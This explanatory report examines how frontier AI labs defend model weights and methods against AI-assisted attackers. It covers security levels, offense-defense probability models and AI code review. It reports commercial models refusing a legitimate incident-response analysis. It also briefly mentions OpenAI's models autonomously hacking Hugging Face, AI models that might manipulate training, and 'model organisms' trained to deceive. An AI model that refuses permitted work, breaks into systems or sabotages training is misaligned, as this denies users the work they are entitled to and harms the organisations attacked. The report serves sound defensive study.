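# AI labs defending themselves with their own AI against AI-assisted attackers

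## What AI labs have to protect, and from whom

Frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train models that are among the most capable of their time. Foreign intelligence services, criminal groups and disgruntled employees have reasons to steal those models or tamper with them, and attackers now use AI. The labs also use their own AI, which is often more capable than anything outsiders can obtain, to check their code for flaws, attack their own networks before someone else does, sort security alarms and look for signs of theft. How well this can work depends partly on what a lab is protecting, since some assets are much easier to steal than others.

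### Model weights

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. For most practical purposes the file of weights is the model, and anyone who copies it can run the model on their own machines.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains the value of a model's weights by what a thief gets to skip. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics chip) and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. A thief avoids these costs and doesn't need the training data or the research behind the model. The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts connect), which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND estimated that running such a model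 costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent training GPT-4 would pay for about 15 trillion tokens. These figures are from 2024, but they show why weights are worth more than most data, such as a customer database, because whoever steals them has a working product that is cheap to operate.

Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out that anyone who holds the weights can remove the developer's safety training. The developer cannot take the file back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

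Model weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because copying them takes time and produces traffic that a lab can watch for or block. But a lab that sells access to its model has to keep the weights on machines that answer requests from the internet, which limits how far it can isolate them.

### Methods, training runs and unreleased models

The know-how for building models is a smaller target and harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief immediate use of one model, a stolen training method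 can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing this technique before publication would not have given anyone a new model immediately, but it would have given them a lasting advantage in making models usable.

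Methods are also harder to secure. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but methods exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable can be explained in a short conversation. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about bribed employees, former employees, and employees who talk too much.

An attacker may also want to sabotage a lab's work rather than steal it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for labs that expect attack by the most capable states, lists a model's inputs among a lab's critical assets because an attacker could poison them or use them to plant a hidden behaviour. It also lists the model's outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation. Thiergart predicted in 2025 that sabotage would become more attractive as rivals catch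 up. A country whose own models are just as good has less reason to steal, but if both sides are using AI to speed up AI research, a setback of weeks or months could decide which of them leads. Labs already plan for this threat. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, sets a goal of monitoring the company's internal development closely enough to catch insiders, outside attackers or AI models manipulating training.

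Finally, labs keep models that they never release. Theo Bearman (2026), in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes several kinds. "Helpful-only" versions lack the usual safeguards, so that researchers can test what the model can do. Researchers train "model organisms" to cheat or deceive in order to study that behaviour. Other versions have extra ability or fewer restrictions in fields such as hacking and biology. A thief who stole the weights of a helpful-only model would not have to remove its safety training, as they would with a public model. Bearman adds that some of these models may never go through the tests that would lead to tighter security, because the lab doesn't plan to release them.

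### Classes of attacker and levels of security

How much protection a lab needs depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money a single operation can use, and matched each class with a security level (SL) that should stop it. The quantities below are rough upper limits.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
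|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100, in several professions | 1 year | $10 million |
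| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders differ from the other attackers in the SL3 row. A resentful researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has access that ten outsiders might spend months trying to get. RAND put insiders in the same row because defending against them takes a similar investment to defending against the outsiders.

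A lab at SL2 keeps its weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and SL5 requires a network with no outside connection except where the model is serving customers. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its row, while an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The non-profit task force behind the draft SL5 standard wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

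All of this is expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would protect against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The scale has another weakness that matters more here: it measures attackers in people, weeks and dollars, and AI changes what an attacker can do with them. Sella Nevo, who also led the RAND work on weights, expected in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that AI models would increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models, with no human directing them, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that the attack took hours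 and would have taken a human hacker weeks. RAND defines the SL2 class of attacker as one capable person working for several weeks. If AI sped up other attacks as much, an amateur could mount an SL2-class attack in a weekend, and a lab would have to strengthen its defences just to stay at the same security level. One incident is weak evidence for that, and because the models belonged to a lab, it is better evidence of what attackers may soon have than of what they had in July.

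### Where the labs stand

In a May 2026 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Bearman placed the frontier labs at roughly SL3, meaning they can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a determined state. Bearman cites no audit, only the labs' own publications and press reports of security lapses, and this evidence is mixed. Anthropic has said it lets only approved programs run on its machines, which is an SL4 measure. It has also said it limits how much data can leave its network, but it does this through network controls, and SL4 requires hardware limits.

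Other estimates are no firmer. A year earlier Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, guessed that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few trying SL4 measures and some well behind. Thiergart called this a personal estimate that appeared nowhere in public. *After Mythos*, published by IAPS, as was Bearman's essay, is more pessimistic. It describes most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, which, taken literally, puts them short of SL3. AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of the labs, looked at plans instead of practice. It found that Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities, but lacks the details that would make the plan credible.

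Labs have a good reason not to publish detailed accounts of their defences, which would help attackers. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly for this reason. In the visible text, the company hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but warns that it cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. SL3 is a reasonable working assumption for 2026, but too uncertain to rely on heavily.

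Some of the shortfall may be beyond any company's power to fix. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, concluded that labs face state threats too large for one firm to handle alone. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the top priority. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and, as the paper discloses, could profit from several of the recommendations. The examples in the disclosure do not include the deterrence strategy.

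### Where attackers get their AI

An attacker can use a public model behind safeguards, an open-weight model, or stolen weights.

The best-known commercial models are closed. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) defines a closed model as one whose developer keeps the weights and gives users access only through an interface it controls. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can refuse it, record it and shut the account. These controls do not keep every attacker out. Anthropic reports coordinated and sophisticated attempts to use its models for espionage, and it wants to automate the investigation of such attacks by January 2027. Safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face's security team asked commercial models to analyse data from the July attack, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder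 from an attacker. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the team instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on machines it controlled.

An attacker can download an open-weight model, retrain it to drop its refusals and run it where no developer is monitoring it. These models are weaker than the best closed ones, though perhaps not by much. In *The Defender's Window*, a post from August 2026, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described the hacking ability of recent open-weight models as "only a few months behind the frontier". A lab can tighten the safeguards on its own products, but it can't recall a model that another company has published.

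Stolen weights would give an attacker frontier ability with nobody supervising its use. If the thief took an unreleased model, that ability could exceed anything on public sale. One successful theft could therefore wipe out whatever advantage over attackers the lab's better models had given it.

### The case for the defender

The labs answer that they have better models and can use them first. While only the lab has a new model, it can run that model over its own code and networks, with full access to both, and fix the flaws it finds. An attacker who arrives months later with a weaker model and no inside access should find less to exploit. Brockman also suggests that AI may change the economics of security in the defender's favour. Models can learn to write code with fewer flaws, and they can produce mathematical proofs that software has the intended security properties, a task that people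 have found intractable. OpenAI sells tools for this work, so it has a commercial interest in this optimism. The same post acknowledges that the company had underestimated its own models' ability to hack real systems.

Brockman divides OpenAI's programme for defending itself into four parts:

- **Securing code:** Codex, the company's coding agent, checks changes to its software, identifies vulnerabilities and helps developers fix them before release.
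- **Defending infrastructure continuously:** models make the first assessment of almost all security alerts and increasingly trigger limited automatic responses, while people keep the decisions with the gravest consequences.
- **Probing for attack paths:** models search the company's systems for weaknesses that an intruder could use, such as faulty settings or accounts with more privileges than they need.
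- **Conventional fundamentals:** the company invests in isolated networks, minimal access rights and independent controls that would all have to fail at once before a catastrophe.

Brockman gives no figures for flaws fixed or intrusions stopped, so the list is evidence of what OpenAI thinks is worth doing, but not of how well those measures work.

Testing the claim means considering one class of attacker and one route into a lab at a time, such as a flaw in its code or a bribed engineer. The attacker's AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed and the lab's AI makes it less likely, so the lab is better off on that route if an attempt is less likely to succeed when both sides use AI than when neither does. The result could differ between attacks on software and attacks on people, and it could reverse once attackers obtain models as good as the ones the lab used.

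## Why one gap is enough for an attacker, and when it is not

A single gap is enough for some attacks on an AI lab but not for others. People who believe that attackers have the upper hand in computer security usually argue that a defender has to close every gap, while an attacker needs only one. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, repeats this argument and reports a worry among experts that AI will widen the attackers' edge by letting them hack faster and on a larger scale. Where the argument's assumptions hold, a lab could use its AI to fix 99% of its flaws and still lose to someone who found one of the rest.

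### Anderson's calculation

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson quantified the problem by imagining a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs, control of the commercial laboratories that evaluate security products, and 10 million hours of testing a year.

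If there are a million bugs and each turns up once in a billion hours, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours. Paddy therefore finds one in the first year. Brian finds 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what its own rates imply, but the argument works with either figure.) Anderson adds that Brian would by then be sending Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would have stopped reading them.

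Anderson considered three things that might remove the attacker's advantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers, or a grey market for swapping bugs with other groups, but that is still far less effort than Brian's. Second, one fix might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) eliminates a whole type of error. Third, designers might make the security-critical part of the system small enough for Brian to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because a small, strict core makes work harder for the software developers whom platform companies want to attract. OpenAI hopes its models will prove software secure, which is a version of the third approach, with AI doing the work that made it too expensive in 2001.

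Suppose a lab has fixed a share c of its flaws and an attacker finds k flaws. If the attacker's discoveries are independent of the lab's, the chance that the lab has fixed all k is c^k, so the chance that at least one still works is 1 − c^k. If the lab has fixed 99% of its flaws and the attacker finds 50, that chance is about 39%. If the attacker finds 500, it is above 99%. If the lab has fixed 99.9% and the attacker finds 50, it is about 5%. When the chance is small, it is roughly k times the share of flaws the lab has left unfixed. So if AI lets attackers find ten times as many flaws, the lab must cut its unfixed share to a tenth to keep the chance about the same.

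The variable c counts only flaws that have been fixed. If a lab's AI finds nearly every flaw but its engineers are months behind on repairs, c is low and the lab is in Brian's position with Microsoft.

### When both sides find the same flaws

Independence is a strong assumption, and it is much less natural for two AI models than for Paddy and Brian. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the two extremes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He imagines a superior defensive AI that finds and deals with a million weaknesses and attack techniques, and an inferior offensive AI that finds a thousand. If each draws at random from a common pool, the attacker wins as soon as one of the thousand falls outside the million. If the million makes up 99.9% of everything there is to find, the formula still gives the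 attacker a 63% chance. But if the better model finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker's thousand are all useless, and the attacker would need a model as good as the defender's.

Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the lab's AI is certain to catch a share r of the attacker's discoveries because the two models search in similar ways, and that the rest are independent. The attacker's chance becomes 1 − c^((1 − r)k). With 50 discoveries and 99% of flaws fixed, it falls from 39% when r is zero to 22% when r is a half, and to 5% when r is nine tenths. An overlap of nine tenths would help the lab about as much as cutting the share of flaws it misses from 1% to 0.1%.

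Before AI was used to find flaws, there was some reason to think that attackers and defenders rarely found the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, cite security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found. They also cite a 2017 RAND study of zero-days, which supports Rescorla's argument but doesn't settle the question. But they suggest that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human testers do, and in their model this greater overlap would help the defender.

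The overlap helps only if the lab runs its model and finishes the repairs before the attacker runs a similar one. Otherwise, both sides know about the same open flaw. Attackers can also try to avoid overlap, for example by using a model from a different developer or by combining a model with a skilled human. Flaws that every current model misses stop being harmless once somebody has a model that finds them.

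### The intruder also has to get everything right

Sometimes a single working flaw is enough for a successful theft, as in the one-gap argument. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read other users' private information directly from the websites that held it, with few other defences in the way. More often, a flaw gets the attacker onto one machine. The attacker must then find out what else is on the network, gain more privileges, move to other machines, reach the data and copy it out, and any of these steps could set off an alarm.

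This gives a second formula, which favours the defender. If the defender has a chance q of detecting the intruder at each step, and the intruder needs d steps, the chance of finishing unseen is (1 − q)^d. With a 20% chance of detection at each of ten steps, the intruder succeeds only about 11% of the time. Even excellent bug-fixing can leave a gap, but monitoring that is quite poor at each step can still catch most of the intruders who get in.

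The result depends on the attack having many steps. With two steps, the same intruder succeeds 64% of the time. Stealing weights should take many steps, since a lab keeps them on guarded servers and copying terabytes is slow. But an employee can leak a training method in one step by explaining it to a rival over dinner, and probably no system would be monitoring that conversation.

It also depends on each step being an independent chance to catch the intruder. Suppose four in five intruders hold a stolen staff login that none of the lab's detectors would flag, and the fifth trips every alarm. The average detection rate at each step is still 20%, but 80% of intruders get through, no matter how many steps there are. If all of a lab's detectors rely on the same logs, or on the same AI model to identify unusual activity, its ten chances to catch an intruder may amount to only one or two. Someone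 must also act on the alarm, which is difficult if most alarms are false.

Finally, intruders can try again. An attacker with an 11% chance per attempt has a 68% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) combines the two formulas. If each of n defences fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. Each added defence multiplies an attempt's chance of success by p, so a small number of extra defences can offset a large increase in attempts. In Lohn's example, five attempts against ten weak defences, each of which fails 43% of the time, have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a breach. If AI multiplied the number of attempts by a million, about 16 more equally weak defences would cancel the increase.

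This is the best theoretical reason to think that a lab can survive very large numbers of AI attackers. But it would be hard to add 16 more defences that all fail independently of one another. If one administrator's password opens five of them, for example, an attacker who has it can get past all five. Lohn also acknowledges that each added defence may slow systems down, annoy users or cost money.

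Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once they have beaten a defence they can always beat it again. Defences then mainly force attackers to make more attempts, each of which risks discovery. With 15 defences that take an average of 20 attempts each to break, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that even one of 100,000 separate attackers succeeds is less than 5%. Doubling the number of defences, the difficulty of breaking them, or the detection rate cuts that chance to around one in a hundred million. The model assumes that attackers do not share what they learn and that the defender repairs every broken defence after catching someone. Both assumptions seem optimistic if the attackers are copies of one AI model working for one intelligence service.

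Speed matters even more than numbers. In another version of the model, each defence only delays the intruder, and the outcome depends on how fast the defender detects intruders compared with how fast they get through. If the two speeds are equal, an intruder has about a 0.005% chance of passing ten defences undetected. If AI makes the intruder ten times faster while detection stays the same, the chance is 37%. A speed-up of this size seems realistic for at least some attacks, since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reportedly took hours instead of weeks. The lab can use its own AI to detect intruders faster, or it can slow everyone down. Lohn mentions transfer limits, lockouts and human approval for risky actions, and observes that files cross a network at the same speed whether a person or an AI gave the command.

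By the end of 2025, Lohn was apparently more worried than these models imply. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), which summarises an op-ed by Lohn, describes AI-assisted hacking as a sign that layered defence may break down against attackers who adapt and operate at scale.

### What changes as both sides invest more

AI makes it cheaper for everyone to look for flaws. If both sides double their effort, does the attacker end up with more usable flaws or fewer? Garfinkel and Dafoe answered this with a simple model. A system has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D, each at random. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

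min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

When attacker and defender invest equally, more investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In a system with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws, because there is little chance of overlap. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. Beyond that, the defender has already fixed most of the additional flaws the attacker finds, so the number of usable flaws falls. It is back to 9 when each side finds 90, and zero when each finds all 100.

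A lab that works harder than its attacker leaves the attacker fewer usable flaws at every stage. But even if the lab always works ten times as hard, the attacker's stock of usable flaws still grows until the lab has found half of all the flaws in its systems. Anderson's figures show the same pattern at a larger scale. The table below multiplies both Paddy's and Brian's testing hours by the same factor, as a shared improvement in AI might, and assumes that every bug matters and that Brian's side fixes each one immediately.

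| Both sides' testing hours, multiplied by | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of bugs Brian misses | Paddy's bugs that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.7% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

Brian has ten thousand times Paddy's resources in every row. If tools improve a hundredfold, Paddy has 37 working bugs instead of one, but if they improve a thousandfold, Paddy almost certainly has none.

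So Anderson's pessimism was right when nobody could test more than a small fraction of a large program, but it may be wrong when AI can search nearly all of it. Even then, a lab may not be safe, because the model measures the number of usable flaws and a thief may need only one. A lab whose attackers are down from 25 usable flaws to 9 is better off but still in serious trouble. The model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest, whereas a lab changes its code all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders have the advantage in the long run if they can find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. They call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, because larger investments could help the attacker while greater overlap between tools helps the defender.

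As both sides invest more, the advantage shifts to the defender only where the defender can, in principle, cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence. Some defensive missiles always miss, and a ship can launch only so many before they get in each other's way. If both sides double their missiles, more of the attacker's get through, and the defender never catches up with further increases. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other attacks on people to future work. Employees seem more like the missile case than the software case, since a lab can permanently remove a flaw from a program but can't permanently stop people from being willing to help a convincing caller.

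### Where AI helps each side

These formulas treat AI as extra effort, but AI helps with some tasks more than others. Lohn's longer study covers nine standard arguments that attackers have an advantage and nine that defenders do, and examines how AI would affect each. It gives no single answer, which is reasonable because "defence" covers everything from protecting a hospital's appointment system to guarding a lab's weights.

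Several of the defensive arguments apply especially well to a frontier lab. A defender designs the network and can record almost anything that happens on it. A defender can also run the largest available models on powerful machines next to the data, and few organisations have more computing power for this than an AI lab. An intruder who wants AI help inside the network has to run a small model on the victim's computers or send information out to a bigger one, and either could raise an alarm. In Lohn's example, the defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, while the intruder can't scan it or copy it out without risking detection. The defender loses this advantage when the attacker can work elsewhere, for example by looking for flaws in open-source software that the lab also uses.

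AI could also help defenders who are short of staff. Lohn (2025) points out in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that much defensive work consists of a huge number of simple jobs, such as cleaning up old code, adjusting settings, installing updates and reviewing alerts. Defenders already fall behind on these jobs, so they have more to gain from cheap labour than an attacker who only needs one good idea.

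But an attacker's AI can be less reliable than a defender's. If an attacking AI fails nine times out of ten, its owner can usually run it again, though this risks exposing a technique. If a defending AI makes a bad change to a critical system, it may cause the outage that an attacker wanted. Lohn recalls the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024, with no attacker involved. Updates may also require restarts, and defenders have to follow approval processes that attackers can ignore. These delays limit the benefit of using AI to write patches quickly.

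Lohn also expects AI to give defenders more code to protect, and more complicated code. If a few models write most of it, they may repeat the same mistakes in many places, and attackers would need to discover each mistake only once.

Lohn concludes that AI will probably make systems harder to break into as long as defenders using AI can deal with new flaws and attack methods as fast as they appear. That condition is sensible but leaves most of the disagreement unresolved. Caleb Withers's CNAS report *Tipping the Scales* (2025) found that AI had historically helped defenders, who used it to spread solutions quickly, but warned that more autonomous models could shift the advantage to attackers. Lohn also notes the common belief that the best human attackers can get into any target given enough time. If that is true of people, expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders, unless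 the defenders had already fixed most of the flaws.

### Well-funded and trailing organisations

All of this assumes that the defender makes the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that most companies don't. It distinguishes "leading-edge" organisations, which treat security as essential and can change their defences quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software and have too few security staff. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

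This kind of neglect used to be a defensible gamble. Attacks took skilled human work, and vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers, so a firm with little worth stealing could expect to be left alone. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this relative safety by making each additional attack cheap. In the investment model, the attacker's investment rises while the defender's stays near zero, so the defender never reaches the point where more investment by both sides helps it.

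Frontier labs mostly belong with the leading-edge organisations. They have money, engineers and the models themselves, and they have good reason to expect attacks. But leading-edge companies are still breached sometimes. Murphy and Stone give the example of Microsoft, which hackers affiliated with the Chinese government broke into in 2023. According to a US government review, this was partly because of an inadequate security culture. A lab may also depend on suppliers and contractors who are closer to the trailing edge, and the one-gap argument applies to them too.

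An essay in Lawfare, another journal on law and national security, takes the comparison further and argues that AI changes least where states attack large, rich organisations. Big networks produce more data, and defensive models improve with more data, so automation increasingly favours defenders as the stakes rise. If so, labs are among the organisations with least to fear from AI-assisted attack. But the essay's evidence runs only to early 2025, before AI models were carrying out whole intrusions by themselves. More data also helps only if it contains signs of the relevant attack, and a lab has a great deal of data on ordinary staff behaviour but probably very little on the theft of its weights.

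### A competition between attacking and defending agents

Few studies have directly tested whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a hacking contest in which each team attacked its opponent's computer while protecting its own. The contest had 23 matches, giving 46 team results, and took place on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each 15-minute match, the two teams received identical computers with built-in weaknesses. Each team ran two AI agents at once, one to attack and one to defend, all using Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The defending agent had full administrator access to its own team's computer, while the attacking agent had only the network address of the opponent's.

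The defenders' advantage depended on how success was defined. They fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers gained entry in 28.3%, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. But defenders often broke something else, for instance by altering remote login settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. When Balassone and colleagues counted only the cases where the defender fixed a flaw and kept every service fully available, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%. Also requiring that the attacker never got in lowered it to 15.2%. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

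The paper calls this near-parity and presents it as evidence against the idea that AI inherently favours attackers. The sample is small, so the evidence for parity is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the attackers' rate of entry and the defenders' rate of fixing a flaw without disruption runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the contest, and the paper urges defenders to adopt software of this kind. The drop from 54.3% to 23.9% is more informative than the comparison between attack and defence, because it measures how much of the defenders' success disappears once they have to avoid breaking things.

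The contest also does little to test the one-gap argument. A defender scored a success for fixing one flaw, even if an attacker could still use another. The platform does not publish a list of the flaws in each machine, so nobody can work out c, the share of flaws that the defenders fixed, which is the number that matters most in Anderson's problem.

Some differences between the contest and a real lab made attacks easier in the contest, and others made them harder. The defending agents started at the same moment as the attackers, with the same model, so the contest did not measure what a lab gains by having a better model months earlier. Attackers had one computer to break into instead of a series of guarded systems, and they faced no penalty for being noticed. But they had only 15 minutes, which was too short for many attacks, whereas a state can spend a year on one. They also could not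 bribe an employee or go through a supplier. The agents sometimes needed people to put them back on course, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable at both attacking and defending.

The need to keep services running is the constraint that carries over best to AI labs. A lab can't switch off its inference servers, the machines that hold the weights and process customer requests, each time a model generates a possible fix. It has to test the fix first, and attackers can still exploit the flaw during testing.

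## Reviewing and repairing a lab's own code with AI

A flaw is fixed only once a patch is running on every affected machine. After finding a flaw, a lab has to confirm that it is real, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else, and install it. AI has made finding flaws much easier, but the later steps have not always kept up.

### From a guess to an installed fix

An AI model looks for flaws much as a human researcher does. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations from April 2026, does this. Given a short instruction and access to a program, the model reads the code, guesses where it might fail and tests the guesses. It then returns a report with a working exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't.

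The testing matters because, according to earlier studies that Mosk cites, models that read code without running it are poor at detecting flaws. If a very long file name might make a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it, a model can supply such a name and see whether the program crashes. Such mistakes, called memory-safety flaws, are the easiest for AI to find because a crash confirms them with almost no effort. A missing permission check is harder to confirm because the program runs normally while it shows one customer's files to another, so the model has to determine who was supposed to see them.

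Some reports turn out to be wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models reported in open-source software, and had confirmed 94.2% of them. The rate was much lower for the data-transfer program curl. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity. Nine were still awaiting assessment, so at most 15 can be real. The two results are compatible, because curl is only one program and the 94.2% covers only findings that reached a human reviewer, while Anthropic now also lets maintainers receive its scanner's findings unreviewed.

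A model may rate a real flaw as more severe than it is. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Relying on Claude's ratings would put almost every finding at the top of a team's list, which would be little help in deciding what to fix first.

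Models also report flaws that somebody already knows about. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they are also evidence about r, the previous section's term for how often two searchers find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common, and that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. This overlap helps a lab only if it repairs the flaws before attackers exploit them.

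For a confirmed flaw, Brockman recommends having the AI agent write a narrow patch and a regression test, which repeats the original attack and fails if the flaw comes back. If the test passes, the patch stops that attack, but a slightly different one might still work, and the patch may have broken something else. In the hacking contest described earlier, the defending agents' success rate fell by more than half once the researchers counted only fixes that left every service running. Those agents had 15 minutes on an unfamiliar machine. A lab should do better because it has its own tests and engineers who know the system, but running those tests takes time.

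A person usually approves the AI's changes to the code. According to Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026), Claude Code Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, rechecks its own findings and suggests fixes but does not apply them. A patch protects only the machines that install it, and publishing it can show attackers where to look for the flaw on machines that haven't. Mosk cites research showing that attacks become more frequent after a patch comes out and that many users are slow to install one.

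### Old code and new changes

A lab can use a model to scan running code, which reduces the number of latent flaws, or to check each change before merging it, which slows the introduction of new ones. A lab needs both, because the long-run advantage for defenders that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe depends on finding flaws faster than new ones appear.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes Aardvark, an agent the company was then testing, which scans whole codebases and proposes patches. A lab has to repeat such scans because a better model finds flaws that the last one missed, so a clean scan is reassuring only until somebody has a better model. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser using Mythos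 Preview. That was more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had caught in version 148.

*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Clinton, gives the fullest account of how a lab uses AI to secure new code. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. It follows written security rules, which the company updates when an agent discovers a new type of bug. Several review agents, each looking for a narrow set of problems, then examine every proposed change, and conventional scanning programs check it too. Anthropic sorts its code by risk, and people must approve changes to the most sensitive parts. Agents can approve some of the other changes, and people later check a sample of those approvals.

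Clinton reports that the share of code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic began requiring agents to show that their findings were valid. Clinton also gives Anthropic's estimate that the new checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Some of the review comments may have nothing to do with security. The estimate is a better measure of how well the checks work, but it covers only known bugs, some of which may not have been security flaws.

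Clinton says that Anthropic's engineers each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the new code has as many bugs per line as the old, and the new checks stop a third of the bugs that used to slip through, each engineer would still release about five times as many bugs as before. Claude may well write cleaner code than people did, which would make the true number lower, but Anthropic has not published the bug rate needed to check this.

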